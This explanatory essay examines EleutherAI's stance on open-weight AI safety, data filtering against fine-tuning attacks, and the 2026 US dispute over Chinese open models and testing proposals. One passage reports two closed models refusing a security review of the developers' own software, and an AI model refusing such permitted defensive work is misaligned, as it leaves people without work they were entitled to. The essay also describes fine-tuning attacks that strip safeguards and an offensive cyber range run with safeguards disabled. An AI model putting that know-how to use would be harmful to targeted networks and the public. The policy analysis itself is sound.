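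The study can look like a concession, since EleutherAI had told the NTIA in March 2024 that restricting open weights would bring comparatively little benefit. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that open-weight systems "are vulnerable to tampering attacks which can efficiently elicit harmful behaviors". EleutherAI added in its own article that "effective safeguards become more important" as open models approach the strongest closed ones. The team also withheld the documents it had filtered out.

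It concedes that the risk is real and grows with capability. EleutherAI had already said in 2021 that it would withhold a model of unprecedented size, so the principle was not new. The experiment used harmless knowledge and weak models, so it did not measure how dangerous any released model was. Neither the paper nor the article proposed restricting open weights, and the paper's abstract begins with their benefits, including transparency and decentralised access.

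EleutherAI presented the work as a way to keep models open. It wanted to centre "the philosophical desires and technological needs of the open AI community" in discussions of safety. Filtering suits that aim because a developer can still publish the weights, the code and all the text that the model trained on, which meets the strict definition of open source, and withhold only the text that was filtered out. A hospital could still run the model privately and fine-tune it on its own records, though the model might lack some knowledge of infectious disease.

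MIRI had told the NTIA that a model that started out without dangerous abilities could be safe to release if it resisted fine-tuning. Filtering is the most direct way to produce such a starting point, but the evidence so far does not show that filtered models resist fine-tuning strongly enough. Filtering usefully hinders people with little data or skill. For an open model that could seriously help someone build a weapon, it would also have to stop capable attackers, and the later tests suggest that they could undo it with few resources.

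O'Brien now largely agrees. He says he is building Geodesic Research, a new safety laboratory, so his recent posts do not represent EleutherAI's position. He wrote that "data filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight safety" and that his paper may have painted "a too rosy picture" by emphasising what filtering can do instead of stressing that attackers can get around it. He worries that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution, though one reader asked which companies were doing so.

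O'Brien still wants open models to remain available, because safety researchers outside the companies need them as subjects of study and as tools for their work. He urged developers of open models to invest heavily in making them resist both fine-tuning and information supplied in the prompt. He thinks this will require scientific advances that nobody has made yet, and that stricter filtering will not remain effective as models improve.

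## 2026: the dispute over restricting open models

In July 2026, US officials considered banning open-weight models from China, and the case EleutherAI had made to the NTIA in 2024 became urgent again. EleutherAI signed an industry letter against restrictions, and Stella Biderman defended open models in her own posts. The best open models were by then only months behind the best closed ones, so neither side could find much reassurance in the idea that open models were weak.

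### Chinese models and the talk of a ban

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that the lag behind the leading closed American models had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from six to nine. In August Z.AI, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.3. The shorter lag left much less time for the kind of preparation the NTIA had planned.

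How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the task. According to a Stanford figure cited by the think tank CEPS (2026), the top closed model was only 3.3% ahead of the top open one on the Arena Leaderboard, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. The gap was larger in hacking, judging by the government tests of Kimi K3.

The Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are not open-source in the strict sense. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) noted that Kimi K3's licence requires large companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, and that GLM-5.3's requires a security review for the very largest firms. He gave EleutherAI's Pythia as one example of an open-source model. The models that officials wanted to ban therefore lacked the published training data that EleutherAI values, but researchers could still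 study their weights.

Officials feared a crippling cyberattack and wanted to protect the American lead, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). They also accused Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called this theft and threatened sanctions. But the administration was divided, and David Sacks, one of its AI advisers, publicly supported open weights.

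A month earlier, the government had shown how quickly people can lose access to a closed model. It prohibited foreign nationals anywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models, and Claude Fable 5 went offline for a time, as Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* recounted. A foreign researcher partway through an experiment on Fable 5 would have had to stop, but nobody could have taken away an open model the researcher had already downloaded. Nobody can recall published weights, which MIRI considers their main danger, but this also protects researchers from such decisions.

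In the week after Kimi K3's release, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former adviser to President Trump, criticised open models on social media. The AI Daily Brief's *The Fight Over Which AI Models You Can Use* (2026) described the row that followed as the loudest in AI policy since DeepSeek's rise. Biderman was among those who answered Ball, and did so in her own name.

### The letter EleutherAI signed

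The industry responded to the reported ban with an open letter dated 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credited Microsoft with organising it, while Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, credited Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. EleutherAI is not among the 25 signatories of the launch version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, and EleutherAI appears in the longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI and Google also signed late, after their absence had made the news, but Anthropic never signed.

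EleutherAI does not appear to have issued its own statement about the ban or any other restriction proposed in 2026. Its signature on the letter is its only known position in the dispute, so the letter's wording matters more than it would if EleutherAI had also published its own reasoning.

Much of the wording matches what EleutherAI told officials in 2023 and 2024. The signatories wrote that organisations can adapt open models to their needs, keep control of their data, and use a cheaper model when they don't need the most powerful one. They warned against concentrating advanced AI in a few hands. They asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, as Biderman had asked the Senate, and for public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, which EleutherAI builds. Their claim that closed models are "not inherently safe" resembles a heading in her Senate submission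 about the hidden dangers of closed models.

The letter's signatories presented open weights as a way for the United States to win the AI era. EleutherAI had never relied on that argument before, and it fits poorly with research that depends on Chinese models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, the signatories did not mention China, Moonshot or DeepSeek. A reader could take the letter as a defence of every open model or as a plan for American models to replace Chinese ones. Supporters of a ban on Chinese models could accept the second reading.

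The signatories also defended distillation as a widely used way to improve and evaluate models, and they wanted targeted laws against unlawful copying of closed models. EleutherAI's earlier submissions had not covered distillation. A broad ban on training with another model's outputs could also affect academic groups, because many of them use language models to write or label training text.

EleutherAI's co-signatories also changed. In 2024 it had joined civil liberties and housing groups in writing to the Commerce Secretary. In 2026 it was one of a few nonprofits that signed alongside hundreds of companies, including its donors CoreWeave, Hugging Face and Lambda. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia earns money from every additional model that needs its chips. None of the 25 original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Commercial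 motives do not make the signatories' arguments wrong, but Biderman had told foundations that the public needs experts with no financial interest in AI's success, and signing an industry letter does less to meet that need than an independent analysis would.

### Whether open models help defenders

The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control them after release and modified versions are very hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to find weaknesses first.

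A case from that summer supports them. The developers of OpenWorker, an open program for running AI agents, wanted an AI system to check their software for security holes. According to *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both refused to complete the review, so the developers used GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which finished it. Security officers at other organisations had complained of similar refusals. A closed model's filter often cannot tell a defender from an attacker, and here it stopped developers from testing their own product.

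Kimi K3 would do the same work for someone testing someone else's product. A closed developer can reduce this problem by verifying its customers and giving defenders a less restricted model, although small teams may find it hard to qualify. Finding a flaw first helps defenders only if they can repair it everywhere before an attacker uses it. Hospitals and water companies often repair their systems slowly, so having the same models as attackers does not guarantee that they can keep up.

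The signatories wanted protections against "real and demonstrated harms", a stricter condition than the clear evidence of marginal risk that the 2024 joint letter asked for. A laboratory test can provide evidence of risk before release, but a harm is demonstrated only once somebody has suffered it, and by then people have the weights. The signatories also said that open release helps people develop safeguards. EleutherAI had stressed the need for safeguards in 2025, but the signatories did not ask developers to have any in place before release.

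### Amodei's reply

On 27 July, Anthropic published a response by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that such models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He also thought a ban on their use by American businesses would not work, since legitimate American businesses are not the most likely to misuse a model.

Amodei mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He argued that published weights mattered little to this risk, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. He therefore wanted to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to stop large-scale distillation. He worried less about cyberattacks, biological attacks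 and badly aligned models, but thought, for much the same reasons as MIRI, that open weights might increase these risks.

For that second group of dangers, he proposed compulsory pre-release tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He wrote that the tests would have to be global to work, which means China would have to agree to them.

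Amodei disputed two claims in the industry letter: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought biology might be the clearest counterexample. Someone with a sufficiently capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, whereas producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Biology supports his objection better than cyberattacks do, because defenders can patch software in a day. He wanted tests to settle such questions, and left open whether they would show that open models are riskier.

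Amodei's proposal includes much of what EleutherAI asked the EU for in 2023, because the heaviest duty would fall only on models above a threshold. EleutherAI's own models would almost certainly be exempt. Above the threshold, a developer would have to submit a model for testing before publishing it, whereas the position EleutherAI signed in 2024 would let the developer publish unless someone showed a marginal risk.

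A useful test of an open model must include fine-tuning by skilled attackers. Thinking Machines, an American developer, included such attacks in its work on its open model Inkling. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, it also gave four outside organisations early access. One was FAR.AI, EleutherAI's partner in the pretraining accelerator, which tried to get dangerous help with weapons and hacking from the model. The testers either found no ability that meaningfully added to the risk from existing open-weight models or judged that Inkling's safeguards were not meaningfully weaker than those of its rivals.

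That comparison uses a moving baseline, a problem that critics of marginal risk had warned about. After Kimi K3, a developer could publish a much more dangerous model than before and still pass. Amodei did not say what score a model would need to pass his tests, so his proposal has the same problem until somebody sets a fixed limit.

Critics also questioned Amodei's motives. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks accused him of regulatory capture, meaning that Anthropic was using fear of AI to obtain rules that only it could easily follow, at the expense of start-ups and open models. Masnick argued that a crackdown on distillation would take away much of what makes open models good, and compared distillation to learning by observing other people's results. He thought Anthropic was being hypocritical, since it had paid authors a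 large settlement over a library of pirated books.

Anthropic does have a commercial interest in open competitors being weaker, and it has released no open-weight models. But the charge is weaker in the case of a group like EleutherAI because less capable models are exempt, and compulsory testing would apply to Anthropic too. It is stronger in the case of a mid-sized company that wants to publish a model near the frontier and has no staff for government testing.

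### Biderman's claim about closed models

In June 2026, before Kimi K3 appeared, Biderman wrote in a post that child sexual abuse imagery was the only clear case she knew of in which closed models are safer than open ones. EleutherAI did not make this claim as an institute.

It is close to the exception in the Stanford letter she had signed two years earlier. But that exception also covered nonconsensual sexual images of adults, so by her earlier standard the list should have had at least two entries.

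The claim is otherwise defensible as an account of documented harm, because criminals who use text models can often get similar help from closed ones. In June, the journalist Uren (2026) reported in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned that AI was speeding up cyber threats. He took their warning to mean that governments no longer believed they could keep strong hacking abilities away from malicious users. If that is right, keeping models closed only delays malicious users' access to those abilities, perhaps not for long.

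Tests of the newest closed models show how much that time matters. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. Real companies would be harder to attack, because the testers had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

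Testing a closed model with its safeguards off shows officials what it could do if its protections failed completely. For an open-weight model, the same test would show what users could do with it normally. If a developer published a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, anyone who bought enough computing power could try the same attack on a real network as often as they liked. This would be a second clear case in which closed models are safer, unless their filters and monitoring worked so badly that attackers could already use them freely.

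Open models had not reached that level in the government tests of Kimi K3. If the general lag of three to five months applied to hacking, an open model would reach it in the spring of 2027. Kimi K3's results suggest a longer wait, and Moonshot's decision to remove hacking data from its next model's training might lengthen it slightly. CEPS concluded more broadly that a company's restraint works only until an open model catches up. By that reasoning, OpenAI and Anthropic cannot protect the public for long by keeping their models closed, and the decision whether to release such a model passes to whoever publishes the first equivalent.

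Biology could produce a larger exception. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that publishing models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where only well-guarded closed models had that ability. Nearly all of those expected deaths come from a small chance of an enormous catastrophe. The paper also argues that open models might save more lives than that by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of AI, because still more powerful systems will probably cause most deaths from AI. Both estimates are guesses, but EleutherAI and its critics disagree about how to weigh these two effects. Someone who expects independent safety research to prevent a later disaster can accept a real risk from open weights today.

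The word "clear" in Biderman's claim excludes dangers that nobody has yet observed, including the most serious ones in the dispute. She was describing the evidence as of June 2026, not forecasting the risks of the next model.

### Which proposals would bind open developers

On 28 July, four days after the industry letter, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories worried that AI systems were taking over AI research while companies raced each other. Willison counted 1,324 signatures by early August, including those of Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

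The letter is not binding, and its signatories asked for the means to slow down AI research, not for an immediate slowdown. This is a much milder request than the six-month pause that Leahy supported in 2023. OpenAI signed the open-weights letter and its chief scientist signed this one, but the two letters do not contradict each other. A tool for pacing AI research would still have to deal with published weights. A government could inspect a company's data centres to see how much research its AI agents were doing, but it would struggle to monitor everyone who had downloaded a model capable of the same work.

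Amodei later made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside frontier laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

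Under this plan and his July proposal on testing, an open developer working at the frontier would need some kind of permission to train a model and would have to pass tests before publishing its weights. A university or small institute would be exempt from the tests. An American law would not reach Moonshot and Z.AI unless China agreed to similar rules or the United States blocked their models at its border, the kind of ban Amodei rejects.

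The proposed wait could also help open models catch up. If they lag by three to five months and the leading American companies paused their research for 90 days, Chinese developers who did not pause could close most or all of the gap. They might gain less, because some may learn partly from the outputs of new American models and would have fewer to learn from. This helps explain why Amodei ties his plan to chip controls and action on distillation, which are meant to keep the American lead large enough to allow a pause.

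Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a testing body modelled on FINRA, through which the US securities industry regulates its brokers. According to MINT Research's *Regulation and Governance* (2026), developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The body would test open and closed systems from any country for hacking, biological danger and deception, and its approval could eventually be required to enter the market. That requirement would bind a foreign company selling a service in the United States, but it would have less effect on weights posted on a public website unless the government also ordered sites such as Hugging Face to remove them.

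ControlAI, where Connor Leahy now works, campaigns for far stronger limits. In 2023 its staff proposed a worldwide cap on training computation that would apply to every developer, whatever they did with the weights. It would be the easiest of these rules to apply to open developers because it would take effect before any weights exist and would not require officials to judge a finished model. The cap would not affect models below it, so EleutherAI could go on training models the size of Pythia and studying those already public, but nobody could publish a stronger one.

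EleutherAI has taken no known position on any of these plans. The letter it signed opposes "premature restrictions on open models" but does not define "premature", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers tests that apply equally to closed models. The institute could support compulsory testing without contradicting the letter, and could contribute to the tests through its accelerator with FAR.AI.

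### Washington's narrower proposal

By November the discussion in Congress had moved from a general ban to limits on where people may use Chinese models. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the spread of these models among American companies, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). The chairs named Airbnb, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and DoorDash, which had signed the July letter. They called the trend a security risk and warned that companies would need years to remove the models later. They wanted to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

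This would restrict the customers of Chinese developers but leave the developers free to publish. Anyone could still download Kimi K3, including the criminals Amodei had in mind, so the measure would do little to prevent misuse. It addresses a different worry, that a foreign developer might have built something harmful into a model that American companies depend on. Outsiders can look for such faults more easily in an open-weight model than in a closed one, but a thorough search would require the training data, which the Chinese developers do not publish.

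EleutherAI would gain from public money for American open models, especially if the government required recipients to publish their data and code. However, it has run large projects on government supercomputers. If agencies applied the ban on Chinese models to the research they fund, EleutherAI could study Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 only on machines it paid for or borrowed from donors.
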